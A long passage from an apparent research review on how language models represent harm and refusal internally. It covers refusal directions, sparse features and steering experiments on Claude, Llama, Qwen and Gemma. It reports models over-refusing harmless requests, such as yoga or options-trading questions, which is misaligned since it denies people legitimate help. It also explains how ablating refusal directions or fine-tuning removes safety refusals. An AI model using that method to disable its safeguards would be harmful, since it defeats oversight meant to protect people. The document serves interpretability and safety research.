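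The adjustment introduces its own errors. A feature with a fixed weight of only 0.01 but an activity of 60 on all ten tokens would get an adjusted weight of 0.6 and rank above the blackmail feature. *Circuit Tracing* reports that many tiny weights become large this way. The adjustment also understates inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are seldom active together, so the adjustment shrinks a connection that researchers would want to find.

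Lindsey and colleagues used these adjusted weights to find which features feed a general harmful-request feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features for particular kinds of harm, including assassination, criminals and blackmail. Many of these features also respond to ordinary text outside any conversation, whereas the harmful-request features respond mostly when a human makes a harmful or inappropriate request to the Assistant. The researchers took this difference as a hint that fine-tuning connects existing harm concepts. The bleach and ammonia graph therefore seems to contain one example of a general pattern, in which many specific harm features feed a smaller set of harmful-request features.

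The researchers then followed the weights in the other direction, from the harmful-request feature to refusal features deeper in the model. To check these, they drew attribution graphs for 200 varied prompts from Sorry-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests for testing refusals, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential, which is why the researchers view refusal as more than a yes-or-no classifier. These features were strongly connected to one another in the adjusted weights, and they formed loose groups when the researchers compared what each one writes into the residual stream.

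This is the broadest evidence in the study because it draws on 200 requests instead of two, and it makes it unlikely that the refusal features in the bleach and ammonia graph are specific to household chemicals. However, the number of features depends partly on the transcoder, since large transcoders tend to split one concept into many narrow features. *Circuit Tracing* describes twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Several dozen refusal features might therefore be fragments of far fewer signals in the model.

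The influence score measures the size of a contribution, and one version treats negative connections as positive, so a feature that works against refusal could rank as high as one that promotes it. A ranking over refusals alone also cannot separate features specific to refusing from those that matter for any reply that begins with "I". The researchers did not ablate the several dozen features across the 200 prompts, so the ranking only identifies good candidates for causing refusal. The main causal evidence is still the ablations on the bleach and ammonia request.

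### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common they are. They also chose cases in which the method had worked. It tends to fail on long or unusual prompts and on decisions that the model spreads over several sentences. The two refusals described here are short, clear and decided by the first word, so they may be simpler than many refusals that matter in practice.

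The substitute model is a further source of doubt. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku reconstructs the outputs of the feed-forward layers with a normalised error of 21.7%. Error nodes represent this error, but researchers cannot interpret them or trace their causes. In one case from *Circuit Tracing*, the model refused a scrambled request for malicious code. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see refusal features on the "Assistant" tokens but could not trace what had activated them.

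Even if the reconstruction were exact, the substitute might not work the same way as the model. The researchers compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A single connection, such as the one from harmful-request features to refusal features, is therefore more reliable than a whole path from the word "ammonia" to "I".

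*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies a more systematic error. In a small artificial model whose workings the researchers knew, cross-layer transcoders replaced chains of several steps with sums of one-step connections. The outputs were still correct, but the transcoders no longer showed the real sequence of steps. Training commonly penalises a transcoder for using many features, which can encourage this error. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour in real language models.

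For refusal, this error would tend to hide steps, so it is unlikely to have created the chain from danger to harmful request to refusal. A direct connection in the graph from danger features to refusal features would be more doubtful, because the real model might pass the signal through intermediate steps.

Because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they also cannot show why the model attended to particular tokens. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the feature for a specific weapon request, the model refused only if its attention patterns were free to change. The arrow from a specific request to a refusal therefore depends on changes in attention that the graph leaves out. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later reported preliminary evidence that harm and refusal features interact through attention in the same model.

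The graphs also show only active features, which makes it easier to explain why a model refused than why it did not. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes an advertisement for bleach alone, presumably because the danger and harmful-request features stay inactive. A graph of that reply would show the features that produce advertising copy, but not whether the harmful-request features lacked input or were suppressed. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph if they already suspect that those features matter, and comparing two similar prompts can help them decide which ones to add. They used such a comparison to find a separate circuit that makes the model decline questions it cannot answer. Comparing the bleach request with the bleach and ammonia request could similarly reveal the inactive features involved in refusing harmful requests, and it could help to explain over-refusal.

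Nobody outside Anthropic can check the original case directly, because the company has not published the model's weights. Researchers can look for the same pathway in open-weights models. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* lets them draw graphs and set features to chosen values, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma. Finding the pathway in those models would show that it is not unique to Claude. Failing to find it would be harder to interpret, since a small model may not have learned that bleach and ammonia are dangerous together, or its transcoder may lack a feature for this.

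## The internal signal that produces a refusal

In the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, several groups of features lie between a recognised harmful request and the first word of the refusal. In open models, researchers have looked for a simpler signal at this point, a single direction in the residual stream that determines whether the model refuses. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in 13 chat models. Those models are now old, and unlike many newer ones, they don't write out their reasoning before answering. Much of the later work on refusal either uses this direction or disputes that one direction is enough.

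### The refusal direction

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer, and at every template token after the instruction, they averaged the internal states for each set and took the difference:

r = (average state on harmful instructions) − (average state on harmless instructions)

The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common, such as the presence of a request, and keeps what differs. It produces one candidate for each template token at each layer. Llama-3 8B, for example, has five template tokens and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidates.

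To choose one direction from the candidates, Arditi and colleagues tested them on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. They looked for the direction whose removal most reduced the log-odds of refusing harmful instructions. Adding it also had to make the model more likely than not to refuse harmless instructions, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged. They excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers because a direction there might represent little more than the word "I", so removing it would only block that word. The directions they chose came from layers roughly a quarter to three quarters of the way through each model.

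The 13 models belonged to the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. For the main test, the researchers used 100 new harmful instructions. They measured the share of refusals with their phrase list and the share of safe replies with Llama Guard 2. Removing the direction lowered both. In Llama-3 8B, refusals fell from 95% to 1% and safe replies from 97% to 15%.

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous". On the instructions used for selection, adding the direction raised the average log-odds of refusal to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B (a probability above 99.9%), but only to 0.1 in Llama-3 70B (about 53%). The selection rule may explain part of this gap, since it favoured directions that worked well when removed and required only a minimal effect when they were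 added. Still, the evidence that the direction is sufficient for refusal is much weaker for the larger model.

The effect of removal also varied. In a separate test, the researchers gave six of the models 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered harmfully, according to HarmBench's classifier.

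| Model | Normal | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With their default system prompt, the Llama-2 models seldom gave harmful answers even without the refusal direction. That prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's default only tells it to be helpful. The wording explains only part of the difference, because giving Llama-2's prompt to two Qwen models lowered their rates of harmful answers by only four to six percentage points. Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to such instructions in general. Across 12 system prompts, Llama-2 7B's rate of harmful answers averaged 30.0% with a standard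 deviation of 23.3 points, compared with 76.7% and 5.9 points for Qwen 7B.

Llama-2 may therefore have another mechanism for refusing that written instructions can activate, or it may avoid harmful content in these cases without refusing. HarmBench's classifier cannot distinguish the two.

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find such a direction. It shows that one direction can control refusal in each model, but it does not rule out others or establish whether this one represents refusal or harm.

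### Concept cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues reported several independent directions that control refusal. They also reported whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. If a and b are two directions, the cone between them contains every mixture of the form:

c = p·a + q·b, where p and q are zero or positive

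A refusal cone contains the directions made by adding refusal directions together with weights. The weights cannot be negative, because moving backwards along a refusal direction makes refusal less likely. The cone of two directions is the wedge between them, and each further direction can add a dimension. The directions inside the cone control refusal, as do those at its edges.

A difference of averages gives only one direction. If a model has a refusal cone, that direction may lie inside it and work as well as Arditi and colleagues found, but it would not show how wide the cone is.

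Two directions can also differ without belonging to separate mechanisms. Suppose that a and b are at right angles, but a later layer uses the signal along a to add to the signal along b. Removing a then weakens the signal along b as well. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the signal along the other unchanged throughout the model. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) follow the same reasoning in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. They found two refusal-related directions about 75 degrees apart in Gemma-2-9B and used interventions, rather than the angle, to show that the two have different roles.

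Llama-3 8B lost nearly all its refusals after one direction was removed, but it could still have several independent refusal directions. Suppose that harmful requests usually activate two independent signals equally, so that a typical state is (1, 1), while harmless requests stay near (0, 0). The difference of averages is then also (1, 1), and projecting it out removes both signals. Removing a direction found by averaging can therefore succeed under several different mechanisms.

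### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single average with a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal. Six categories concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern requests that the model cannot fulfil, including those that treat it as a human being, and two concern requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last category comes from a test set for over-refusal. For each category, the researchers compared 32 prompts that a model should decline with 32 that it should answer, using Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

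In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for over-refusal were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise cannot explain this spread, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of at least 0.97.

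Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the models answered 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones. They had chosen the prompts so that an unsteered model would refuse half of each group. At full strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. Results in the other two models were similar for most categories. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised the two rates to only 65% and 70% in Llama and left both near 50% in Qwen.

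The reasons given in the refusals varied with the direction. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as human, all of its refusals cited its own limits, such as being a text-based program that cannot act in the world. Along the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its refusals called the request unclear. Along the direction for inappropriate topics, all of its refusals cited safety or ethics. These figures come from 25 prompts per direction, with a language model as judge. Llama followed the pattern less closely. Along the direction for requests that treat it as human, its refusals most often cited safety (48%).

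Different directions can have the same effect on how often a model refuses if later layers respond to something the directions share. Suppose a state has two numbers, x and y. The model refuses if x + y is greater than 1, and x − y determines which kind of refusal it writes. Dangerous requests produce the state (3, 1), incomplete requests produce (1, 3), and harmless requests produce (0, 0). The two refusal directions are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the cosine between them is 0.6.

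| Starting request | Intervention | New state | x + y | x − y | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add danger direction | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | Refuses, citing safety |
| Harmless | Add incompleteness direction | (1, 3) | 4 | −2 | Refuses, citing missing information |
| Dangerous | Remove incompleteness direction | (2.4, −0.8) | 1.6 | 3.2 | Refuses, citing safety |
| Dangerous | Remove the average of both | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | Answers |

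Adding either direction raises x + y by 4, so a researcher who only counts refusals cannot tell the two directions apart. Researchers can distinguish them by removing them instead. Projecting out the incompleteness direction weakens the refusal of a dangerous request but does not prevent it. Projecting out the average of the two directions prevents both kinds of refusal.

The directions also have similar effects under steering partly because of a ceiling effect. Once a model refuses nearly everything, refusal rates can't differ much between directions. At a lower strength, the direction for hate speech made Gemma refuse all the benign prompts, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47% of them. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strength.

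The categories might differ in topic rather than in the reason for refusing. To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite each prompt so that it kept its topic but invited a different kind of refusal. They then recomputed the directions and used them to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals citing those limits rose from 6 to 26. Three rewrites towards safety had smaller effects, raising the number of safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two other rewrites did not increase the intended kind of refusal. The directions therefore seem to partly reflect the reason for refusing, but the evidence is uneven.

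### Removing the category directions

A safety direction does not account for every kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues removed a single direction derived from safety prompts and tested Gemma on 47 prompts per category, all of which it normally refused. Gemma no longer refused any of the prompts about hate speech, crimes or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in each of the four categories where the obstacle was missing information or the model's limits.

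Removing the direction for a single category often stopped almost no refusals. In Gemma, removing any one of ten of the eleven directions stopped fewer than 5% of 227 refusals. The researchers take this to mean that each direction transfers poorly to other categories. However, the directions also failed on closely related prompts. Removing a direction derived from WildGuardMix, a general collection of safe and unsafe prompts, stopped only 2.5% of Gemma's refusals in the safety categories, even though those categories included prompts from WildGuardMix. Removing a direction derived from a different set of 32 unsafe WildGuardMix prompts stopped 95.7% of them, so the choice of prompts mattered more than the category in this comparison.

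Arditi and colleagues searched for the layer and token position where removing the direction worked best, whereas Joad and colleagues used one layer and one token position for all the directions in a model. Some category directions might have had a larger effect if they had come from a different layer or token position. A failed removal is therefore weak evidence that two categories of refusal have separate mechanisms.

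The results for mixed directions are also less clear than they first appear, because Joad and colleagues give different figures in their main text and appendix. The main text reports that a direction built evenly from all eleven categories stopped 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. The appendix lists those same figures under other methods of choosing prompts, and its averages for the evenly mixed directions are 35.0% in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma. The Gemma average is still far higher than any single category achieved there, but the best single category did better than the mixed directions in Llama (39.8%) and Qwen (91.8%). Gemma thus provides the clearest case for a component that all eleven categories share.

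The researchers also looked for this shared component among sparse-autoencoder features. For each of eleven categories, they ranked 16,384 features at Gemma's layer 20 by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. 893 features ranked in the top 1,000 for every category. The researchers describe these as a reusable core, supplemented by features for particular topics and styles of refusal.

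The true core is probably much smaller. Khindkar and Povarova report an average of about 91 active features per token for an autoencoder of this size at the same layer, so lists of 1,000 features probably include many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The steering results are better evidence. Directions built from only the ten highest-ranked features in each category raised refusals much as the full directions did, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

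### Removing sparse features

Researchers can suppress a few sparse features, rather than remove a whole direction, and see whether the model still refuses. Yeo and colleagues did this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first found features closely aligned with the refusal direction, then chose those with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the reply. Sets of 20 features, drawn from all layers, were enough to control refusal on 100 requests from each of three collections.

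Neither step was reliable by itself. Features chosen only for their similarity to the refusal direction worked in Llama but not in Gemma, and features chosen only for their effect on the first word did poorly overall. Yeo and colleagues think the second method did poorly because a refusal extends over many words.

The researchers then selected features separately for seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were selected for every category. Suppressing these common features weakened refusal more than suppressing the category-specific ones did, even in the category those specific features were selected for. In Llama, suppressing the category-specific features had little effect.

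However, the researchers held one group of features at its normal values while they suppressed the other, so the experiment resembles a restoration test. If a feature for violence causes refusal by activating the common features, suppressing it while holding the common features in place preserves the refusal. The result in Llama therefore suggests that the specific features act mainly through the common ones, but it does not show that they are unimportant when the model runs normally.

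Other features may matter only after an intervention. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), Prakash and colleagues searched the same two models for sets of features whose removal turns refusal into compliance. They started with features near the refusal direction, discarded the unnecessary ones, and modelled how the rest interact. They found redundant features that, as Joad and colleagues describe them, stay dormant unless researchers suppress earlier features. These resemble the backup in the toy pathway.

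Because of this redundancy, any method that ranks features by their activity during normal refusals would miss the dormant ones. The redundancy may also help explain why removing a whole direction is so effective. When researchers project out a direction at every layer, they also remove whatever a backup feature later writes along it. If they suppress only a fixed list of features, backups outside the list can still activate.

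Khindkar and Povarova used feature removal to compare how Gemma-2-9B refuses harmful requests with how it refuses self-reference requests, such as "What is your system prompt?", which it also normally declined. Using ten prompts of each kind and ten ordinary questions, they picked the 250 features at layer 20 that best distinguished each kind from the ordinary questions. They set these features to zero and tested the model on 20 harmful and 20 self-reference prompts.

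| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Self-reference requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harm features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |
| Random features | 100% | 100% |

The samples are small. With 20 prompts, a 55% refusal rate is 11 refusals, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 74%. A drop from 100% is very unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain.

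The random control is also weaker than it looks. If about 91 of some 16,000 features are active at a typical token, a random set of 250 would include only one or two of them, so removing it would barely change the model's state. The self-reference features in the other row of the table are a better control, because the researchers chose them by the same method and in the same number. Removing them stopped only one of the 20 refusals of harmful requests.

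Both reasons for refusing might still lead to the same refusal signal. If one set of features detects harm and another detects questions about the model itself, removing the harm features would leave self-reference refusals intact even if everything after detection were shared. Khindkar and Povarova considered this possibility and repeated the experiment at other layers. They favour two separate mechanisms because the two sets of features had their effects at different depths. But at layer 31 of 42, removing the harm features also made the model comply more with self-reference requests. They suggest that features this late encode the language of refusing, whatever the reason for it. That would be compatible with two detectors and a shared final stage.

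They also tested whether the features could make the model refuse ordinary questions. Setting the harm features to their usual level on harmful requests made the model refuse 8 of 50 questions, and setting the self-reference features the same way made it refuse 7. A random feature set of matched size caused no refusals in 150 attempts. The effect is specific to these features, but changing them in one layer is far from enough to produce refusals reliably.

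### Refusal wording and compliance

A model can stop using refusal phrases without complying. The 55% in Khindkar and Povarova's experiment comes from a classifier that detects typical refusal wording. When a language model judged the replies produced after the harm features were removed, it counted 70% as formal refusals and another 5% as deflections, so most replies still withheld help. Average compliance rose by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 1.50.

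The gap was wider for self-reference requests, where removing the self-reference features mostly changed how the model declined. The refusal rate measured by the wording classifier fell from 100% to 35%, but average compliance rose by only 0.20, with an interval that included zero. The judge labeled 40% of responses as formal refusals, down from 65%, and 50% as deflections, up from 35%.

Khindkar and Povarova also deliberately changed the wording of Gemma's answers. They computed a harm direction by the difference-of-averages method and added it while the model answered ten self-reference requests. At the highest strength, words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same size. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the requests but gave different reasons. When the researchers asked for its safety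 guidelines, it said that it could not provide information that might harm others.

The word list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of danger. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests changed the wording much less. The harm direction therefore appears to influence both whether the model refuses and how it explains the refusal, while the wording of self-reference refusals seems to depend more on later steps.

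Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3 8B and asked the model to repeat a refusal sentence. It could still write the sentence, even though it no longer refused the corresponding harmful request. This is only one example, but it suggests that the direction affects the decision to refuse and not just the ability to write the usual refusal phrases.

The same researchers found replies whose wording didn't match their content. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, one altered model explained that it is round, without using a refusal phrase. Another began with a standard refusal and then gave harmful advice. After removal, 15 of Llama-3 8B's 100 replies were safe but only 1 contained a refusal phrase, so at least 14 were safe without one.

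A better classifier reduces such errors but cannot settle every case. Joad and colleagues had three people label 450 replies, from Gemma or another model, to prompts from the over-refusal test set. On the 401 replies where all three agreed, the trained classifier WildGuard matched their label 96.3% of the time, and a search for refusal phrases matched it 90.0% of the time. The remaining replies were mostly ambiguous. For instance, when a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what kind of food the friend liked, and WildGuard counted this as a refusal.

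A request for more detail is often the right response to an incomplete prompt. Some of the "refusals" that remained after Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction may therefore have been useful clarifying questions, which we wouldn't expect a refusal direction to control. If so, counting them as refusals affects the comparison between categories of refusal.

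## How models represent harm separately from refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the comparison that Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction could not separate harm from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful requests that it accepts. The internal state for a refused harmless request should resemble the states for other harmless requests if it represents harm, or those for other refused requests if it represents the decision to refuse.

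### Two places in the prompt

The researchers studied Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They had noticed that these models refuse less often without the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, so they compared each model's internal state at the last token of the request with its state at the last of these start tokens. The model has processed the whole request at both points.

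At each place and layer, they averaged the states for refused harmful requests and, separately, for accepted harmless ones. They then scored the exceptional requests by which average they resembled more:

score = cos(state, refused harmful average) − cos(state, accepted harmless average)

Suppose a model accepts a harmful request. If its state at the last token of the request has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with the two averages, the score is 0.2, and the request resembles refused harmful ones. If the cosines at the last assistant-start token are 0.5 and 0.7, the score there is −0.2, and the request now resembles accepted harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of reversal on average in all three models:

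| Requests | At the last token of the request | At the last assistant-start token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Resemble refused harmful requests | Resemble accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Resemble accepted harmless requests | Resemble refused harmful requests |

The pattern held through most layers at the last token of the request. At the last assistant-start token, it appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2. Of the tokens tested, including neighbouring ones, only the last token of the request sorted both exceptional groups by harm in every model.

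The evidence from accepted harmful requests is less direct than it appears in the table. The researchers explain in their appendix that they looked for such requests separately at the two places. They found them more easily when the prompt stopped at the last token of the request, because the models accept more harmful requests there. The model might therefore refuse some of these requests in normal use, so it would not be surprising if they resembled refused harmful requests. The refused harmless requests do not seem to have this problem.

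### The harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as a difference of averages, like the refusal direction, but used the states at the last token of the request. Adding this direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse it. In Llama-3, adding it worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of requests. The refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where the model refused every request. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that models use the harm signal when deciding whether to refuse, but that it is not always enough to cause a refusal.

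The harm and refusal directions are nearly orthogonal. In Llama-2, their cosine similarity averages about 0.1. For comparison, the model's hidden states have an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction when it refuses a request, and −0.14 when it accepts one.

A low cosine is weak evidence of two concepts, because the researchers computed both directions from largely the same kinds of requests and changed only the token at which they measured. A model's internal state at the end of a user's sentence differs in many ways from its state at a template marker, and the model could store one concept differently in the two places. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared the refusal and harm directions at the same token, the last one of the request, in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Their cosine was 0.977, which Reblitz-Richardson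 attributes to overlapping prompts in the two comparisons. The claim that the directions represent different things therefore depends mainly on what happens when researchers steer with them.

### Asking the model about harm

Both directions can cause refusals, so researchers cannot tell them apart by counting refusals. Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion task, in which a stronger harm signal should make the model say yes. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The table shows how Qwen2's answers tended to change when they steered it along each direction.

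| Request | Intervention | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Shifts towards "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

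Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse in an ordinary conversation but answer "Certainly" in this test. A signal that only promoted refusing words could not do both, so this is good evidence that the direction affects how the model judges the request. The researchers saw the same pattern with other wordings of the question and in Llama-3, although they had to adapt the wording for each model because small models sometimes answered the original request instead of the question.

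The test is less informative about the refusal direction because "No", the answer that means a request is harmless, is also a word typical of refusals. If adding the refusal direction made the model judge a request more harmful but also made it favour the word "No", the two effects would oppose each other and the answer might not change. The same problem applies when researchers subtract the direction from a harmful request. The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it does not establish that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged.

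Zhao and colleagues also applied the two directions to different tokens, which makes the two rows for each request harder to compare. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the assistant-start tokens, because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect. That weak effect still suggests that the refusal direction does not carry the same harm signal as the harmfulness direction, since adding the same signal to the request should have changed the model's judgement. They also took harmful-minus-harmless directions from several tokens and applied each to the same part of the prompt. In Qwen2 and Llama-3, the direction from the last token of the request changed the most answers.

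Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson changed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's answers and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by adding a harm direction. A stricter repeat on the Llama model used a random direction of the same size as a control. In that test, the harm direction changed no answers and pushed the model slightly towards calling requests safe.

### Harmless requests refused, harmful requests accepted

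XSTest, a public collection of prompts for measuring over-refusal, contains harmless questions with alarming words. One is "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" A strangle is a way of trading financial options, but Llama-3 replied that it couldn't provide information on how to strangle options. A model might make this mistake because it represents the question as harmful, or it might represent the question as harmless and refuse because of something else.

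To tell these cases apart, Zhao and colleagues gave each request a harm score at the last token of the request and a refusal score at the last assistant-start token. They averaged both scores over all layers. In Llama-2, the two scores rose together among requests the model handled correctly. But the harmless requests it refused had clearly negative harm scores, and many of the harmful requests it accepted had positive ones.

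The researchers also classified each request as harmful if its harm score was positive. The accuracy of this classification on the exceptional requests shows how often each model's harm score was right when its reply was wrong.

| Model | Refused harmless requests scored as harmless | Accepted harmful requests scored as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
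| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

Over-refusal therefore seems to arise mostly after the model has correctly represented the request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for an older hypothesis that shallow features of the wording can trigger refusal. In the proposed pathway, a word such as "strangle" might activate features that promote refusal without activating a general representation of a harmful request, though the researchers did not trace such a connection. Llama-3 is a partial exception because its harm score was wrong for about a fifth of the harmless requests it refused.

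Models differ in whether they represent the harmful requests they accept as harmful. Llama-2 nearly always did so but answered anyway. For Llama-3 and Qwen2, the harm score did little better than chance, so in many cases these models may have accepted the request because they did not represent it as harmful. Some of the requests, which came from Sorry-Bench's 44 categories of unsafe request, may also be borderline. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 identified only 37.3% to 59.4% of them as harmful.

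Zhao and colleagues found a clearer case by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harm scores for those requests hardly changed. The models had previously refused such requests, so borderline content is an unlikely explanation. The fine-tuning appears to have changed what the models did with the harm signal but left the signal mostly intact.

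### Topic, style and kinds of harm

Researchers usually take harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, which differ in more than harm. Zhao and colleagues took many of their harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of short commands, and many of their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions for training assistants. A direction that separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones might partly reflect crime as a topic, or the style of a collection.

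The over-refusal results rule out the simplest version of this objection, that the harm score just detects alarming words. The refused XSTest questions contain words such as "kill", yet the models' internal states for them resemble those for harmless requests. However, the researchers' harmless examples also included the XSTest questions that the models answered, so the refused questions may have resembled those examples partly because they share a style.

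Matched pairs provide a stricter comparison. Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of requests with similar wording. In one pair, one user wants to steal from an employer and the other wants to manage the employer's funds honestly. In GPT-OSS-20B, a harm direction still separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones by about five standard deviations. Matching removes most differences in style and some in topic, but the paired requests must still differ in some words, because those words make one of them harmful.

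The steering results are also hard to explain by style alone, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that represented only the style of AdvBench would change the model's answer about harm. Topic is harder to rule out, because if the direction made a request seem to be about crime, the model could well answer that the request might cause harm.

"Harmfulness" may also combine several signals. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of harm in the CatQA collection. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. They then subtracted harmfulness directions from requests in the hate, harassment and violence category and repeated the reply inversion task.

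| Direction subtracted | Harmful requests answered "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |

Each figure is for the layer where the intervention worked best, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Even at those layers, the general direction hid only about half of what the specific direction hid. This agrees with the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which many features for particular harms feed into a smaller number of harmful-request features. The similarity of the refusal directions also fits Joad and colleagues' finding that the directions for hate speech and help with crimes nearly match in Gemma.

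A harmfulness direction computed from a few collections of examples may miss harms that those collections leave out. When Zhao and colleagues tested their harm score on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, it identified only 34.0% of unsafe messages in Qwen2 and 31.7% in Llama-3. On OpenAI's content moderation test set, the Qwen2 score identified 21.5% of sexual content. After the researchers added about 50 examples from that category to the harmful average, the score identified 94.1%. Part of the difficulty is that many texts in that set are not instructions. Even so, the result is evidence that the harmfulness direction does not capture the model's complete concept of harm. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

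### What remains when refusal is gone

If a model represents harm separately from refusal, it should still recognise harm after researchers remove its refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson tested something close to this by removing the direction at one layer in each of three models, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of new harmful requests each model refused, the accuracy of a probe for moral content, and the model's own accuracy on 48 multiple-choice moral questions.

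| Model | Refusal rate | Probe accuracy | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 → 0.475 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

The probe results are the weakest part of this evidence. The probe detects moral content in text, but does not test whether the model recognizes a user's request as harmful. Like any probe, it can show that a model represents information, but not that the model uses it. The task may also be too easy for the probe's accuracy to reveal a partial loss of the moral representation. In OLMo, a probe for moral content scored 100% at all 25 stages of training that Reblitz-Richardson examined, including stages when the representation was still changing.

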